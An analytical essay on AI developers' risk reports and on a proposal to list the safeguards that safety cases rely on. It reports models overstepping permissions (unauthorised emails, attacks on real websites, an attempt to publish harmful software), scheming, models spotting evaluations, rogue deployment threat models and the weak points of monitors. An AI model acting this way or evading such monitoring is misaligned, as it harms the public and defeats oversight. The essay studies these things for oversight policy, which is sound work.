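METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the separate report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but doubted the reasoning in several places. It disagreed mainly over the tests for dangerous goals, whose results could look too good if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

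METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Most of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released its report on 11 February, so METR was relying partly on something outside the report it was reviewing.

The problem was worse in the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

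Anthropic listed two mitigations in this section, continued monitoring of its models' research abilities and continued checks for dangerous goals. These could alert the company to changes but would not stop a model already capable of doing the research. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on Opus 4.6's inability to do it. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show what the model couldn't do, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

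METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

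METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The conclusion may well have been right, but the section didn't include the evidence that made it believable.

Three days after publishing an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that specialists had attacked one key component of its monitoring to look for weaknesses, not the full system. The dated correction is valuable because a safeguard deserves less credit if testers have attacked only part of it.

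### The August report

Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It also set out its argument more formally than in February. For each kind of misalignment, it broke the risk into three factors:

Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that nobody prevents

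Anthropic adds up this risk for three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, serious unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and serious unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The last factor accounts for safeguards that catch a model misbehaving. In principle, a reader could set that factor to 1, as in an unmitigated analysis, to see how much risk the safeguards have to remove.

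The factors aren't independent. Anthropic believes serious misalignment is unlikely partly because it has monitored its models closely and seen no sign of it. It also relies on this monitoring to catch a misaligned model before the model does much harm. If the monitoring is poor, both factors are underestimated.

Suppose that the chance of misalignment seems to be 1% and that a tenth of the harm would get through. The product is 0.1% of the full harm. If poor monitoring has hidden the truth, and the real figures are 5% and a half, the product is 2.5%, or 25 times as much. (These numbers are invented, because Anthropic mostly uses words such as "low".)

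Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. This concession is clearer than anything in the February report because it identifies the most important claim.

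But this support is a limit on what the models can do, and such limits are getting harder to establish. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of its strongest internal model than in earlier reports, and the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had disclosed, but was slightly less reassured afterwards because he had expected stronger arguments. He doubts that dealing with eight pathways shows much about dangers nobody has listed. He is inclined to call the risk "medium".

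He also infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. In February, the company listed mandatory human review as one of its safeguards. If he is right, a Claude model now does much of the reviewing that the earlier conclusion depended on people doing. Readers can't tell from the February report how much that matters.

An outside reviewer might have pressed these points. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request external reviews of risk reports. The trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

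### Safeguards that weren't where people thought

The August report gives an example of a listed safeguard that was missing where it was needed. The February report describes the filters Anthropic uses to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters weren't running on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

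A list of safeguards could have helped here, but only if each entry included where the safeguard had to be running. Jefferson Lab's entries have an "Applicability" field for this. To fill in such a field for the filters, someone would have had to check every way people reach the models, and might have come across the contractors.

The boundaries meant to isolate tests also failed. Developers often test a model's ability to attack computers in a simulated network, which is harmless as long as the model can't reach the real internet. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic counted 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, and that models attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

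In the most worrying incident, Anthropic says, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish harmful software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic then edited the record to make this clearer and ran the model again. It still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

In these tests, the claim that the model couldn't reach the internet served the same purpose as the claim that the gas would stay in the room in the workshop. It was the reason nobody outside would get hurt, and it was true only while someone maintained the boundary. In February, Anthropic's list of measures for internal use included sandboxes for some coding agents, but not the isolation of its tests.

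Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, extended monitoring to most other internal work by its AI agents, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

The February report had already described models overstepping their permissions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager when it wrote code or used a computer's graphical interface, and took risky actions without asking. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the model's simple goal of finishing its work. The company changed Claude Code, its coding tool, to reduce the problem there, but found that written instructions didn't reduce it when the model used a graphical interface.

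A restriction can be in place and still fail if the model prioritizes finishing its task, which is a different kind of failure from a missing filter. If safety depends on the model complying with a restriction, the developer is relying on the model's trustworthiness as well as on control, and both belong on the list of safeguards. The developer doesn't have to trust a model not to send email if the model has no access to email.

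### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish evidence about their safeguards. Google DeepMind includes safety cases in its safety framework, and both companies issue system cards, which describe a model's risks and what the developer did about them. Feakins and colleagues regard much of this material as an implicit argument. One example they give is research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In that research, training models to reason about written rules cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%.

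That result shows that the training had a large effect in those tests, but not whether any decision to release a model depends on the training, or what would make up for it if it stopped working. When an argument is implicit, readers have to guess which safeguards it relies on. Anthropic's risk reports have gaps, but they leave less to guess because the company states a conclusion and gives the basis for part of it.

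Some risks may be missing from most of these documents. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment could spread from one running copy of a model to others. It says that the only company to discuss this explicitly is Anthropic, in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. This gives Anthropic slightly too little credit, because it had already explained in February why it expected people or monitors to notice such a spread. If a developer hasn't considered the risk, nobody can say which of its safeguards would contain it.

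For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

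METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. This reassurance rests mainly on the agents' limits, which METR expected to weaken substantially within months. Safety would then depend more on the companies' safeguards.

The four companies also gave METR the models' raw written reasoning, which is useful evidence about the models' motives. Anthropic's monitors rely on this reasoning too. If other companies' monitors do the same, a training change that made models less honest in their reasoning could weaken safeguards across the industry at once. Anthropic disclosed in August that its training had exposed the models' reasoning to grading, the kind of pressure METR had asked about in 2025.

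Readers can't use METR's report to compare the companies' safeguards. METR tried not to invite comparisons, let companies redact or anonymise their private information, and allowed any of them to withdraw quietly before approving what METR could publish. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But an engineer at one of the companies would still have to ask for the private version to find out which of its safeguards METR's conclusion depended on.

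## Whether AI developers should have to list the safeguards they rely on

METR has asked for something close to a list of credited safeguards, though only as advice to one company. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR complained that readers couldn't tell which evidence mattered most. For example, Anthropic gave three reasons for believing that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but didn't explain which were more important. METR wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it came out differently or proved wrong.

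This applies the gas room test to evidence. METR classed the problem as minor because it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, but it is a bigger problem for anyone deciding whether the company can retire an old monitor.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tried this on four leading models of the time. They asked about dangerous chemistry in terms mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer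 than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the mild questions correctly.

o1's refusals therefore matter more than Gemini's, because someone who got past them could get more chemistry knowledge from the model. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. A developer could do the comparison properly, because it can test its own models without safeguards.

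Comparing a model with all its safeguards to one with none shows only what the safeguards achieve together. To find out which ones the safety case's conclusion depends on, the developer has to remove them separately and in combination. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to a model that has refusal training and a filter. With both in place, five requests get a useful answer. Without the filter, eight do. Refusal training can't be switched off, but the testers can use a version of the model that never had it, and then nine do. With neither safeguard, 700 do. The developer can remove either safeguard with little effect, but not both, so a list should record them as a pair.

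OpenAI already has a document that resembles a fault schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's framework, under which staff compile a "Safeguards Report" on a planned release. They identify the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to the safeguards against it, and describe how well those safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also promises that if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI will keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate this. Publishing a list of its safeguards would be an obvious way to do that.

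Other work concerns how to judge safeguards once someone has named them. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. UK AISI also offers developers a template of questions to go with it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on that plan with a worked argument that safeguards keep risk below a chosen level. It addresses developers' lack of a systematic way to turn the results of test attacks into an estimate of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have begun to explore structured documents that cover individual controls and how well they work together.

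Nobody appears to have proposed that AI developers keep a binding register of credited safeguards like the one at Jefferson Lab, so objections to the idea have to come from general arguments about safety cases and transparency.

### Whether the comparison with other industries misleads

Some AI safety researchers distrust comparisons with aircraft and nuclear plants. An aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and much of their work is managing that complexity. An AI product may be fairly simple software built around a few models that nobody understands well. The dangers that most worry these researchers also involve an opponent, either the model itself or a person trying to misuse it. They think protecting against these dangers is more like guarding an organisation against disloyal staff.

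They are right that failure rates mean little against an opponent who adapts. Their point is weaker as an objection to a list, because a list can help catch a company's own oversights, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A list won't stop someone who finds a way past a working filter, so the developer still has to pay people to attack the filter.

A related worry is that companies or politicians could capture the regulator. If the law requires only a safety case that satisfies the regulator, they can press it to accept a weak one. A list of safeguards offers some protection, because an outsider can more easily check whether a named filter is running than judge whether a long argument is convincing.

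A more pessimistic argument is that companies won't manage to write a convincing safety case when it matters most. Suppose a company builds AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, and wants to show that the AI has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The company would need security that could stop the most capable states from stealing the model. It would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Even if the evidence on scheming were favourable, a sceptic might still put the probability of scheming at 3%, and other safeguards would have to reduce the risk by a factor of twelve to reach 0.25%.

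The sceptics expect a company that fell short to carry on, because a pause of several years would leave it unable to compete. Some of them think a relatively careful company would be right to carry on, since it could use its AI to reduce the danger from more reckless companies.

If the sceptics are right, governments should ask developers for something less demanding than a full safety case, and a list of safeguards is much less demanding. A company that can't honestly put the risk below 0.25% can still write that it puts the risk at 5%, and that the figure would be higher without four named safeguards. The sceptics tend to prefer risk reports, partly because they worry about confirmation bias in safety cases, and a list fits into a risk report just as well.

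Their argument does show a limit to what listing safeguards can achieve, though. At Jefferson Lab, the beam stops when the envelope is violated because the government can insist on it. If nobody outside an AI company can make the company stop, its managers can carry on even after reading that a listed safeguard has failed.

### Attackers, trade secrets and redactions

A public list could help attackers a good deal if it gave the exact topics a filter covers or the weaknesses its testers have found. Disclosing only that the filter exists would help them little, since anyone can find that out by sending a dangerous request.

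AI models may read the list too. METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data, so that a model would have to work them out itself. A detailed account of a company's monitors would be at least as useful to a scheming model as those discussions. METR ended its own review with a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find a document and keep it out of training data, though this works only if they look for it.

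Developers can keep the sensitive details in a confidential annex, but then readers have to trust that the annex doesn't undermine the public version. Anthropic dealt with this by showing METR its pilot report with and without the redactions, and asking for a public opinion on four points:

| Criterion | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Scope: how much the company removed, and of what kind | Fairly small cuts, each marked in place, about data filtering, training, differences between models and the status of internal research |
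| Justification: whether the stated reasons hold up | Yes; the cuts prevented misuse or protected commercially sensitive information |
| Balance: whether the cuts are fair to the public as well as the company | Yes; publishing the details would have brought little benefit or done harm |
| Materiality: whether the missing text affects any disagreement with the report | Only the details of how much more computing went into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it, mattered to METR's assessment |

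METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the material details, and the public version now explains what the company had shared.

Materiality is the most useful of these tests for a list. A credited safeguard is material by definition, so a developer could redact how it works but would have to disclose that it exists and that the safety case's conclusion depends on it.

METR has since given a similar assurance about four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

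*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes METR's access to confidential material as a good way to ease fears that developers lie about their safety tests. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that the work with METR "helped accelerate some changes in our practices". This access is beneficial, but METR gets it only when a company agrees.

Governments can also be secretive. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for federal reviews of advanced AI systems. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process and urged him to publish the framework. There is a good case for keeping a company's answers confidential, but hiding the questions is much harder to justify, because outsiders then can't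 tell whether the government asks companies which safeguards matter.

### Keeping a list up to date

Developers change their models and filters often, so a list could soon be wrong. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August report covered events up to a month before publication, a gap that Mowshowitz thought would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while". Industry complains that reports every six months are too frequent, because they take safety researchers away from their research to produce redundant paperwork.

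A register is easier to maintain than a long report, because staff can change one entry when they change one safeguard. A company could require staff to update a filter's entry before releasing a new version of the filter. If an entry includes the date of the last test, readers can also see when the entry is out of date.

If developers listed their safeguards only when releasing new products, the list would miss the period before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. To cover this period, developers would have to start the list when employees start using the model.

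### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice, California's law and the White House accord do not require AI developers to list the safeguards they rely on, though the EU's code comes closest.

Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code is a voluntary way to comply with them. Independent experts led the drafting of the relevant chapter, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs up must write a "Model Report" for the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. These provisions bear on safeguards:

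| Measure | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | Leave a safety margin that allows for someone circumventing, deactivating or subverting the safeguards |
| 7.2 | Justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |
| 7.3 | Describe all safety and security safeguards, including the limitations of the safety ones, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities |
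| 7.6 | Update the report if one of the conditions under 7.2 occurs, or if the model or its use changes materially; for its most capable models, update it at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them |
| 10.2 | Publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, leaving out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

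Measure 7.3 should produce a full inventory of safeguards and something like an unmitigated analysis, but the inventory doesn't separate the safeguards the safety case relies on from the others. The workshop owner could comply by describing the alarm and the fan without explaining that the technicians' lives depend only on the alarm.

Measure 7.2 comes closer to requiring a list of safeguards. The owner would have to write that his justification fails if gas can leave the room, and a good inspector would then ask what keeps it in. However, the developer decides which conditions are reasonably foreseeable and how precisely to state them. A condition as vague as "if our safeguards prove less effective than expected" might be accepted, and it would not help an employee who wanted to know whether a particular filter mattered.

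The AI Office could close most of this gap through guidance, without changing the code. It could ask developers to mark, in the inventory under 7.3, each safeguard that the justification under 7.2 depends on. This would take little extra work for a developer that already knows which safeguards those are, and a developer that doesn't know should find out before releasing the model.

California's law, SB 53, is less specific about safeguards. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish a framework describing how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risks, how they review whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they use third parties to assess them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far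 outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet these requirements without identifying any of the safeguards its conclusion depends on.

The law does cover some of the period before release, since large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years. This section of the law doesn't require an independent reviewer to judge the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic.

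California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could help hold developers to a list of safeguards, because an entry such as "the filter runs on every route to the model" is either true or false. But it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such precise entries out of any document where the law doesn't require them. Developers are more likely to write precise entries if every developer has to.

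The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and a board committee that receives the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

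According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

An auditor needs to know which safeguards a company relies on before checking whether they work. If the company chooses what to list, it may omit the same safeguards that it omitted from its risk report. The January standards would be a good place to require each company to list every safeguard that its conclusions about risk depend on, and to let the auditor challenge omissions.

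### A register entry for a misuse filter

Jefferson Lab's entry for a nitrogen orifice could serve as a pattern for listing an AI safeguard. In an invented example, a company sells access to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A filter checks every question and draft answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The company's specialists estimate that a novice would need at least 20 hours of unfiltered help, because the novice would have to understand each answer before knowing what to ask next.

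| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of safeguards engineering, by name |
| What depends on it | The claim that a novice can't get substantial help with biological weapons from the model |
| Assumption | A novice needs at least 20 hours of unfiltered help; specialists repeat the estimate for every new model |
| When it applies | Whenever anyone outside the filter's test team can get answers from the model, whether through the app, a partner's product, a contractor platform or an internal tool |
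| What it must achieve | Block at least 99% of 2,000 dangerous test requests before the user sees any of the answer; withstand two weeks of attack by six specialists who know how it works, without their finding a reusable way past it |
| Tests | Every hour, 20 requests that the filter normally blocks, on every route; all 2,000 before any change to the model or filter reaches users; the specialists' attack every three months and before each new model |
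| Substitute | The last version of the filter that passed all 2,000 requests with the current model; otherwise, for up to three days, a cruder filter that blocks every question about disease-causing organisms |
| When service must stop | On any route that has no working filter or substitute 15 minutes after a failed test; on all routes, if staff learn of a reusable way past the filter and can't block it within 12 hours |
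| Restart | A safety committee from outside the product team approves it |

The time limits come from the 20-hour estimate. If the filter stops working just after an hourly test, staff find out an hour later and have 15 minutes to install a substitute or cut off the route. Users therefore get at most 75 minutes of unfiltered answers, and a novice would have to use the model during 16 such failures to get the 20 hours he needs. If the next model explains biology so well that he needs only one hour, a single failure is enough. The company would then have to test every few minutes or find another safeguard.

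The 12-hour limit is weaker because the 12 hours start only when staff learn of the problem, and an attacker may have been using the same trick for weeks by then. The company depends on its specialists to find such tricks first. The 99% score mainly helps staff see whether a change has made the filter worse.

The entry applies to every route, but staff can test only the routes they know about, so they should compile the list of routes from records of who has used the model. A contractor platform without a filter would then fail its first hourly test.

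The company could publish the owner's job title, the claim that depends on the filter, the kinds of route it covers, the rule for stopping service, and the date and result of each major test. It would show the test requests, the known weaknesses and the exact timings only to the auditor and any regulator, because the timings could help an attacker decide when to try. Someone outside the company should approve the limits that determine when service stops. Stopping service is expensive and would disrupt customers who have done nothing wrong, so a company that sets its own limits will be tempted to make them loose.

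The same form is much harder to complete for a safeguard inside the model. Anthropic's risk reports rely heavily on the model having no dangerous goals. The company could name an owner and schedule tests for this, but a model with dangerous goals might pass the tests if it recognised them. If the goals turned out to be dangerous, the company would also have no substitute safeguard to switch on, so it would probably have to state on the form that it must stop using the model. Having to write this down would give a developer a strong reason to build safeguards that still work if it is wrong about the model's goals.
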